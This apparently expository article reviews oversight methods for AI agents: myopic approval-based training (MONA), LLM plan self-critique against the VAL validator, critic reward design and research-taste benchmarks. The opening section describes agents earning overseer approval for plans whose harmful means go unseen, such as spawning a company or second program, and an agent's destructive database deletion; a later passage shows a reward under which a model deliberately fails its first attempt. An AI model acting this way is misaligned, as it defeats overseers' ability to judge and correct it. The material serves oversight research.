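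| Overseer predicts the step's value to the agent | Asks whether this command will help the agent succeed | The command looks useful and isn't |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Pays forecasters to estimate the final score | They foresee a high score and don't mention the trick behind it |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Completes the migration on a copy | The step steers her into completing the trick |
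| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Watches the agent complete it on a copy | Any trick that also works on the copy earns approval |
| Agent finishes the real task | Waits for the final result | As in ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS is closest to the option where the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, since a simulated shopper acts on the advice. The method is safe from persuasion about the facts, but advice can still steer the shopper towards a product whose faults the simulation doesn't show. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's value to the agent will often be the best choice, but they haven't compared the six options on a realistic task.

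### The dispute over myopic training

The argument for MONA is that agents learn only plans that people predict to be good. But people make those predictions by working out a plan's consequences, and they can get them wrong. Filan raised with Lindner an example that Richard Ngo published in 2020, in which an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time and a supervisor judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book. The book the agent is working towards is full of propaganda for AI. If the imagined propaganda persuades the supervisor, or the supervisor notices only that the book will sell, the supervisor approves the opening. Training then reinforces a plan that spans many steps, even though it rewards only one step at a time.

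A short calculation supports the objection. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $s'$ be the state that follows, and define a reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives $M(s,a)=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$, the equation for an action's best long-run value under the reward $R$. The policy that earns the most approval at each step is therefore also the best long-run policy for some ordinary reward. Training one step at a time doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, so MONA's safety has to come from how people decide what to approve.

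Lindner replies that a harmful plan may be optimal under MONA but still unlikely to arise, because training has to reach it through small changes that each earn approval. Suppose an agent can collect an undeserved reward of 10 five steps from now. With $\gamma=0.9$, ordinary reinforcement learning adds $0.9^5\times10=5.9$ to the value of the action that leads to it, whether or not anyone foresaw the trick. Under MONA, that action gains nothing unless the overseer expects it to lead to something good.

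An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees both the reward and how the agent will get it will object. Filan argues that the danger is an overseer who correctly expects a good result but doesn't see the bad means behind it. This could happen when an agent sets up a company or a second program to pursue a goal, since the overseer may be sure that the goal will be met without knowing how. Lindner found it hard to imagine a person making this mistake after thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could predict the result without revealing the means. He said he had no general method for avoiding the problem.

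Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner suggested having someone judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of its result after a day. A step must also be too small to do unacceptable harm, and in the PocketOS deletion a single destructive command did that much harm. Before an agent with access to live data runs each such command, someone who knows which databases it will affect would need to approve it.

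## Checking a plan against known rules

Written rules alone determine whether some plans work, so nobody has to forecast the consequences. A program can then mark a model's verdict on each plan as right or wrong, and neither an evaluator's mistakes nor luck affects the mark.

### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, A and block B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A plan to pick up A and then stack it on B fails at the first step, because the hand can pick up a block only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

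Researchers write such rules in a formal language called PDDL. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A valid plan for this problem has four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2. Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
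| 3. Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 4. Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, the hand is empty, B is no longer clear |

An automatic validator does the same bookkeeping. Let $s$ be the set of facts that are true at some point. The plan may use action $a$ there only if all its preconditions are in $s$, and the new set of facts is

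$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{del}(a)$ contains the facts the action makes false and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ those it makes true. The plan is valid if every action passes this test and the final set contains the goal. The standard program for this is VAL. As *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains, it also identifies the first action in an invalid plan whose preconditions fail.

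The validator has to update the facts after every step, because an early step can make a later one impossible. If the hand stacks C on B instead of putting it on the table, it can still pick up A, but it can't stack A on B because B is no longer clear. A plan can also satisfy every precondition without reaching the goal, as this one would if it stopped after step 2.

Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, while finding one may require searching a huge number of sequences. Many researchers therefore expected language models to be better at checking plans than at making them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt this reasoning. If a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, they argue, a task's computational difficulty is a poor guide to how well the model will do it.

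### GPT-4 as its own checker

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested the idea in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether the plan was valid. If it answered no, its criticism went back to the planner for another attempt, up to 15 times. Accuracy was 40% with one attempt, 55% with self-critique, and 88% when the plan validator VAL checked the plans instead. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the self-critique system finally produced.

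A validator and a loop of attempts can both raise accuracy without any improvement in the model's judgement. Stechly and colleagues separated these effects by removing parts of the system one at a time. Their Blocksworld results, again for GPT-4 on 100 problems, were as follows:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% |
| Most common answer among 15 attempts | 42% |
| Up to 15 attempts, GPT-4 criticises its own plans | 55% |
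| Up to 15 attempts, VAL reports only whether each plan is valid | 60% |
| 15 fresh attempts, VAL picks out a valid plan | 68% |
| Up to 15 attempts, VAL also reports the first error | 87% |

Extra attempts barely raised the score when the system chose the most common answer. They added 28 points when VAL was used to choose the answer, although GPT-4 received no feedback and did not judge the plans itself. Telling GPT-4 about the first error added another 19 points.

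Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little, and that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable validator. That fits two of their four tasks, where 15 fresh attempts solved slightly more problems than feedback on the first error did. It fits the other two less well. Fresh attempts solved 28% of problems in an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 38% for feedback on the first error, and 68% in Blocksworld, compared with 87%. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that GPT-4 could also use VAL's error messages. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed.

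GPT-4's errors as a checker depended heavily on the wording of the problem. In Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Self-critique lowered the share of problems solved there from 4% to zero. The new names would not affect a program that follows preconditions and effects, so GPT-4 was evidently relying on more than those rules.

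### The price of a false acceptance

A critic that catches most errors can still leave a user with mostly bad plans. Suppose that 30 of 100 plans are valid, and that the critic accepts 90% of the valid plans and 40% of the invalid ones. It accepts 27 valid plans and 28 invalid ones, so only 49% of the plans it accepts are valid. In general, if a share $v$ of the plans is valid, and the critic accepts a share $a$ of valid plans and $f$ of invalid ones, the valid share of accepted plans is

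$$\frac{va}{va + (1-v)f}.$$

Teaching this critic to accept every valid plan would raise the figure only to 52%. Cutting its false acceptances from 40% to 10% would raise it to 79%. When most plans are bad, the false acceptance rate matters far more than the false rejection rate.

More attempts don't make an accepted plan more likely to be valid. If each new plan has the same 30% chance of being valid, and the system stops at the first one the critic accepts, that plan has a 49% chance of being valid regardless of the round. With a perfect validator, 15 attempts would yield a valid plan 99.5% of the time.

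Real problems also differ in difficulty, and when the planner can't solve one, every attempt is invalid and each round gives the critic another chance to accept a bad plan. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 19%. (Their reported overall accuracy of 71.8% doesn't match their error counts, which imply about 82%.) If its mistakes were independent, a critic with that error rate would have a 95% chance of accepting at least one bad plan within 15 rounds. These repeated chances may explain much of the gap between this 19% and the 84% (38 of 45) in the earlier study, which counted only each run's final plan.

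### Self-critique with the rules spelled out

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from the same basic loop. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models from 2024, with up to ten rounds of criticism and no outside validator, and used VAL only to mark the final plans. The last column of the table shows the results when VAL replaced the model as critic.

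| Task (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

Taking a majority vote among five critiques raised the first result to 89.3%. On the same problems, self-critique raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

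The main difference from the earlier studies was that the critic was told to copy out each action's preconditions, check each one against the current facts and write down the resulting facts, which is roughly what VAL does. Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions in stages on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. Accuracy after ten rounds was 79.5% with the full instructions, 74.4% without the list of rules, 64.0% when they also dropped the three-part procedure, and 57.5% when they finally stopped asking the model to verify each action. Accuracy was about 56% with a single attempt and no critique.

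The form of the problem mattered too. With the older studies' prompts and problems in plain English, self-critique raised Gemini's accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With problems in PDDL and a request for step-by-step reasoning, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%. Much of the dispute about whether models can check their own plans therefore stems from how researchers asked them to. A better model may also have helped, since no one ran the new prompts on the original GPT-4.

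Bohnet and colleagues did not test extra attempts without critique. But extra attempts can't raise accuracy this much unless something helps tell good plans from bad ones or improves the later attempts, and here only the model could do either. The model's most common remaining mistake was again accepting an invalid plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, even a perfect critic raised accuracy to only 37.3%, because the model rarely produced a valid plan for the critic to accept.

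### What reasoning models can check

Newer models do very well at simple plan checking, even without elaborate instructions. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a public set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 80.4%. Their figures imply that GPT-4o accepted about 3% of invalid plans but rejected 32% of valid ones, the opposite of GPT-4's tendency in 2023. GPT-5 may have seen some of these problems in training, since PlanBench appeared in 2023.

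In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model that checks plans well can still do badly on other questions about planning. They tested open-weight models on problems from 13 domains and used a program to mark the answers. When reasoning step by step, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93.1% of questions about whether a plan was valid and 76.2% of questions about what an action would change. Its accuracy fell to 56.9% on which facts could ever become true and 6.9% on which actions could ever become possible.

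The last two questions require a model to consider every route through the problem, while checking a plan requires it to follow only one. Across the model families, larger models and longer reasoning improved the skills that involve following one route step by step, but hardly affected those that involve considering every route. In the database migration, a model would need the first kind of skill to confirm that a given list of commands works, and the second to recognise that no order of commands allows a return to the old server.

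Yes-or-no questions can hide the weakness. On questions about possible actions, models using step-by-step reasoning averaged 63% when they only had to judge a suggested answer, but 3% when they had to produce one. Qwen3.5-27B also did better on reachable facts when the researchers gave it a complete list of the situations the problem allowed, scoring 70.0%. Its score fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to compile that list, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem.

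Huang and colleagues then compared the models' verdicts on proposed answers with those of a simple classifier that read the models' activations. The classifier was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. The gap was clearest for questions about what an action changes, where the classifier reached 88%, so the models' activations held information that their verdicts didn't use. For questions about which actions are possible, the classifier reached only about 58%. This suggests that the activations mostly lacked the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that rewarding more candid answers would help little. All the models had already been trained, so the comparison can't show whether feedback training created the gap.

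Models have also become better at making plans, though unevenly. Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that, on problems needing 2 to 30 actions, four models ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases. They seldom recognised impossible problems, despite being warned that some were impossible, and didn't inspect the current state before acting even when they could. Success depended mainly on the underlying model, and the most expensive prompting methods cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising the average success rate. The paper advises developers to use a validator to block any action whose preconditions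 aren't met.

A validator needs formal rules, but most plans are written in ordinary language. Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for a program to check. GPT-5's accuracy was lower with this method, at 95.9%, and 6.9% of its translations gave no usable result. Some translations passed without fully matching the original plan, because the program's check is exact but covers only the translation.

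### Actions in a changing world

Checking preconditions shows whether an action is allowed. An agent also needs to know whether the action is a good one, which depends on what may follow. In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) used six simulated environments to ask models whether an agent's action was the best available, and compared the answers with those of an expert program.

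| Environment | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking (cross a small grid) | 73% | 98% |
| Door Key (find a key, open a door) | 75% | 100% |
| Four Rooms (navigate between rooms) | 69% | 81% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 74% | 76% |
| HierarchyCraft (gather materials, make tools) | 85% | 91% |
| Robomimic (lift an object with a robot arm) | 50% | 46% |

R1, a reasoning model, was nearly perfect in the simplest grids but no better than chance with the robot arm, where positions and movements vary continuously. When it had to choose the arm's next movement itself, it was never right. Models given an image of the scene did better than those given a written description.

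Some of the higher scores are weak evidence that a model understood the task. The researchers tested every action available in each situation, about 11 in HierarchyCraft. If only one of them is best, a model that always answers "no" is right 91% of the time, which is the same as R1's score. R1 also chose the best action itself 78% of the time, which is better evidence that it understood the task.

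Seeing the steps that follow can make this judgement easier, as it does for human evaluators. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of unfinished ALFWorld plans with scores from GPT-3.5, a much older model. The correlation was 0.13 when the model saw only the steps so far and 0.29 when it also saw three further steps. On mathematics problems, however, the extra steps slightly lowered the correlation for Llama 3.

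### Training a critic

All these experiments used existing models without training them further. Their gains came from better instructions, extra attempts or an outside validator, and none compared the same model's checking before and after feedback training. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of feedback either, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Formal rules offer a good training signal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning for a model that writes plans. Developers could use the same verdict to train a critic. Suppose the critic gets 1 point for each real flaw it reports and loses $c$ points for each one it invents. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar penalty for wrong answers. Reporting a suspected flaw then raises the critic's expected score only if the chance that the flaw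 is real exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With no penalty, the critic does best by reporting every suspicion. With $c = 1$, it should report flaws that it thinks are more likely than not to be real, and with $c = 4$, only those it is more than 80% sure of. A very large penalty teaches it to report few flaws, so it accepts more bad plans.

CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find errors in code, is an early example. People inserted bugs into programs, so each had at least one known flaw, and evaluators compared critiques of those programs. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. Because its reward came from people's preferences, a convincing description of an imaginary bug could still earn approval.

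Developers can instead reward a critic when its comments lead to a better plan. Let $v_1$ be 1 if the original plan is valid and 0 if not, and let $v_2$ be the same for the revised plan. A reward of $v_2 - v_1$ gives the critic 1 for a repair, −1 for making a valid plan invalid and 0 if the plan's validity doesn't change. To credit only the criticism, developers also have to subtract the improvement that a plain request to try again would have produced. If the planner repairs 20% of its failed plans after such a request and 50% after reading the critique, the critique accounts for 30 percentage points.

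Under this reward, if the planner can't repair an invalid plan, the critic gets 0 whether it rejects or approves the plan, so it never learns to warn the user about such plans. Training it to do so requires a separate reward for correct verdicts.

When one model writes both attempts, a bonus for improvement can also backfire. If each correct attempt earns 1 point and correcting a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, two correct attempts earn 2 points, but a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns 3. The model therefore scores higher by getting its first attempt wrong. SCoRe, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, used a bonus for improvement, but began with a stage of training that kept first attempts close to those of the starting model. On mathematics problems, revising made the starting model's answers worse on average, but improved them after training. This result compares a model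 before and after feedback, but a model can learn to revise well without being able to identify which of its final answers are still wrong.

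## Predicting which research plans will succeed

A validator can reject a plan that breaks a rule, but a research plan can follow every rule and still fail. Suppose a lab wants its chatbot to invent fewer sources and can test only one of two ideas. In one, the chatbot looks up each source in a library catalogue before answering. In the other, developers train it on conversations in which people admit that they don't know a source. Both ideas are feasible, and sensible researchers could defend either. Only an experiment will show which works better, but the lab has to choose before running one.

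Research taste is the ability to make such choices well. It involves judging whether an experiment can answer its question, whether the method will work, and whether the answer matters. A plan can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, counting the invented sources in 1,000 old conversations is almost certain to work, but it may teach the lab nothing new.

To train a model's research taste, developers need labels for past research. They have tried three kinds.

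| Training signal | What the label records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured results | Which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark | How well the benchmark reflects the real aim |
| Citations | Which of two papers other researchers cited more | Fame, fashion and publicity |
| Journal decisions | How prestigious a journal published the study | Each journal's preferred subjects and styles |

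All three are hindsight feedback, because they depend on what happened to the research later. But only measured results record whether a method worked.

### Learning from measured results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from AI conference papers. Each item describes a research goal and two methods, and the task is to predict which method won on more benchmarks. Both methods' results come from the same paper, since two papers might differ in their data or settings. The researchers left the results out of the descriptions, dropped ties, and paid students to check the items against the original papers. This left 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.

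The system uses a search program to find and summarise earlier papers on similar ideas, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs with known winners then makes the prediction. The system was right on 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search program but no fine-tuning. Untuned reasoning models such as o3 did about as well as untuned GPT-4.1 or slightly better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after fine-tuning on the same pairs. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have drawn partly on knowledge that GPT-4.1 already had but did not use when simply prompted.

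Wen, Si and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to establish. They asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the prediction only if it was right both times. If a model gives the same verdict in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs, and a share $a$ of those verdicts are right, its score is

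$$\text{score} = c \times a.$$

A model that guesses every answer at random is consistent on half the pairs and right on half of those, so it scores 25%. One that guesses once per pair and repeats that guess scores 50%. GPT-4.1's 52% therefore amounts to guessing only if it was almost always consistent. If it was consistent on 75% of pairs, 69% of its verdicts on those pairs were right. Training can also raise this score just by making a model more consistent, without teaching it anything about research. Greater consistency alone can't explain the tuned system's 77%, because that score requires at least 77% of its consistent verdicts to be right.

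The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and gave them 45 pairs on subjects they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each subject, chosen after the answers were marked, raised this to 60.0%. The tuned system scored 64.4%, with 29 correct pairs against the majority's 22. Because there were so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's score runs from about 50% to 77%. The experiment is better evidence that experts struggle with these predictions than of how far the model is ahead.

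A model could do well on such a test by using shortcuts, such as always preferring the more specialised method. To check, Wen, Si and colleagues had a language model propose features that might set apart the ideas the system favoured, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of a given feature, and 68.5% of the time when the losing idea did. The system may therefore rely on some of these features, but none of them explains most of its success. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas made little difference.

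The hardest test used ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 ideas, about half from a language model and the rest from people, spending an average of 103 hours on each. After removing ties, Wen, Si and colleagues paired 33 ideas with the standard methods they were meant to beat. The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%. The 95% interval is about 47% to 78%, so this result alone can't rule out guessing. Always choosing the standard method might also do well on such pairs if most new ideas fail.

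### What reinforcement learning added

Wen, Si and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to output the winner directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model reasoned before it answered. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks and used 869 for testing. They also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, and on the conference pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues. A prediction again counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation.

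The reinforcement learning used DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Here a correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and a small extra reward depended on the format.

| Qwen3-8B's training | NLP leaderboards | Other fields | Conference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
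| No further training, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Supervised, winner only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Supervised, reasoning and winner | 37.5% | 29.3% | not reported |
| DAPO alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Supervised reasoning, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Supervised reasoning, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

Reinforcement learning with DAPO alone raised the model's leaderboard score from 25.3% to 72.7%. Supervised training on the winners raised it more, without any written reasoning. The best reinforcement-learning run beat supervised training by three or four points on the other two tests, though the gap on other fields is small enough to be partly chance.

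GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1% on the leaderboard pairs and 46.0% on other fields. The small model's lead largely disappeared outside the subject it trained on. Mule and colleagues treat 25% as the chance level, but their trained models gave consistent verdicts on more than 85% of the leaderboard pairs. If the models were equally consistent on other fields, guessing would have scored at least 43%, so scores of 46% to 49% may reflect little skill. The pairs from other fields also included near-ties, which the team mostly excluded from the leaderboard pairs.

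The leaderboard result may overstate how well the model forecasts. The researchers put no idea in both the training and test sets, but they did not separate the sets by date, so Qwen3-8B may have read about some of the winning methods during pretraining. On the conference pairs, the team compares its best result of 67.5% with untuned GPT-4.1's 51.4%, but Wen, Si and colleagues report 77.0% for their tuned system.

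The reasoning often had little to do with the prediction. During training with DAPO alone, the model stopped writing reasons and gave only an answer. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. With Dr. GRPO, which produced the best results on both outside tests, the reasoning shrank to superficial remarks, such as a claim that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Only supervised training on reasoning followed by DAPO produced coherent explanations, and even those may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

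Training on written reasoning also failed to help GPT-4.1. Wen, Si and colleagues sampled its explanations, kept those that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned it on them. Its accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 77.0% when it was trained only on which idea won, without explanations. They suspect that a model near chance writes unsound explanations even when its answer is right. If so, training it on lucky guesses with plausible reasons would teach it little about which ideas work.

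News events are another source of outcomes for reinforcement learning. A model forecasts whether something will happen, and developers reward the forecast once the answer is known, ideally with a proper scoring rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on questions generated from news reports. The model's accuracy and calibration both improved, and it matched much larger models on later events. News supplies far more resolved questions than research does, and the test events can come after all the training data. But a lab choosing between research plans also needs to know what would have happened under the other plan, which forecasting an election doesn't require.

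### What citations can teach

Benchmarks can measure only some research; they can't settle, for example, whether one mathematical theorem matters more than another. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses citations, which it treats as a research community's collective verdict. Its 720,341 training pairs match preprints from the same subfield and about the same date. In each pair, one preprint has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. A model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them, and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the preprint with more citations.

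The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, again counting only answers that were right in both orders.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
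| Attention in news, social media and other sources | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The improvement on 2025 papers remained when the team used only papers published after the model's release, so memory of those papers can't explain it. Some gains in smaller models are less impressive than they look. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3% to 61.9% on the first test, but it started far below guessing because it seldom gave a consistent, usable answer. Much of its improvement could come from learning to give one.

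A model can predict citations by recognising good work or by recognising what will be popular. To make the second less likely, Tong and colleagues built two controlled tests. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair linked to the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subfield. The second used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were closely related, as measured by a separate language model. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the trained models weren't just learning to recognise famous authors or broad, fashionable topics.

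These controls don't separate merit from popularity. Two papers by the same researcher can differ in how catchy their titles are, how timely their claims are, and how easy their software is to use, and any of these can attract citations without making the idea better. Learning what is popular could also explain the improvement at predicting online attention, since Tong and colleagues acknowledge that such attention doesn't track scientific quality. Peer-review scores are closer to merit, but reviewers read the same abstracts and may respond to the same polish. A sharper test would use pairs in which the less-cited method performs better in experiments, because a model that had learned only popularity would do worse than chance at picking the better method.

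The difference between citations and research quality matters more when a judge trained on citations becomes a reward model. The team used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train two other models to propose research ideas. Three strong language models then predicted whether the new proposals or those from before training would get more citations. For the larger of the two trained models, they picked the new proposals 81.5% of the time. They did so 73.0% of the time when the training used an untuned judge, so learning from citations accounts for at most a modest part of the gain. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows that training can produce proposals that look more citable, but not that they would lead to better research.

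### What journals can teach

A journal's decision to publish a study reflects the judgement of editors and reviewers, and it comes long before citations accumulate. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models on where studies were published. Field experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results or authors. The model had to name the journal's tier from the pitch, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

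The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field and tested on articles published after June 2025. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Every fine-tuned model across the eight fields beat its untuned version, by 35 points on average. Untuned frontier models averaged about 32%.

In management research, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches. Excluding ties, their majority verdict was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best tuned model. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on thousands of examples of what each tier publishes, while the editors knew the field but had no practice at this unusual task. The editors agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

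The prediction target is a journal's prestige, which Gong and colleagues treat as a proxy for the field's evaluation, not as true quality. A model can predict prestige from features that have little to do with quality. For instance, if top psychology journals favour broad theories and lower-tier ones favour applied questions, a model can learn that difference without learning to recognise a strong study. The data also contain only published work, so they leave out ideas that every journal rejected.

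As with predicting research results, direct training on the answer worked better than reinforcement learning with written reasoning, at least in management. The tuned models also tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. One likely reason is that direct training uses the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. An editor could act on the model's most confident judgements and read the other pitches herself.

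### How well current models judge proposals

These training experiments compared models before and after learning from one signal. Two benchmarks from 2026 test finished models that haven't had such training. In *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, models choose between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. At first, another researcher agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When Baig and colleagues kept only the revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. After they required a gap of at least two points between the scores and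 limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares one score for each proposal, drawn from researchers outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank most of them.

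Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. Some errors came from models often judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them, although the models and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved models' accuracy by 17 points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from models misunderstanding the task, although 18 pairs are too few to say how much.

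Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, test a narrower judgement, which is whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. Reviewers' scores for soundness supplied the labels, with 641 proposals rated high and 458 low. The twelve models accepted most of both:

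| Instruction to the model | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the proposal | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject it unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

The stricter instruction made the models reject more sound and unsound proposals, but not get better at telling them apart. Averaging the share of sound proposals accepted and the share of unsound ones rejected gives 58.9% with the first instruction and 58.2% with the second, where guessing would give 50%. If a lab had 100 proposals and 20 were sound, an average model would approve 18 sound proposals and 59 unsound ones with the first instruction. With the second, it would approve 7 sound proposals and 16 unsound ones, so the lab would waste fewer experiments but reject most of the sound proposals.

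The conference reviewers had read full papers with results, so a disappointing result may have lowered some soundness scores. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 proposals without the results. Models given the first instruction still accepted 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound, so the reviewers' labels don't fully explain the leniency. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes lenient judgements to preference training, but whether feedback caused the leniency can't be determined from these results, which come from finished models. Leniency also varied widely between models, from GPT-5.4, which accepted 35% of unsound proposals, to Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 98%.

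### Why the rankings differ

A small change in the task can change how the models rank. On a score that combines both kinds of error, GPT-5.4 came first of the twelve models in *SoundnessBench* with the first instruction. With the second, it came last because it rejected every proposal, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. Asking models to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, because they can't reject both. A lenient model can therefore judge single proposals badly but compare them well.

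The proposals were also selected differently. *SoundnessBench* leaves out papers with middling scores, so its good and bad proposals should be relatively far apart in quality. In *TASTE*, a model wrote the proposals and helped select the best ones over several rounds, which probably removed many obvious flaws. The remaining differences in quality depend more on which problems matter and which methods will generalise. Being good at spotting a missing control group might therefore help a model little in *TASTE*.

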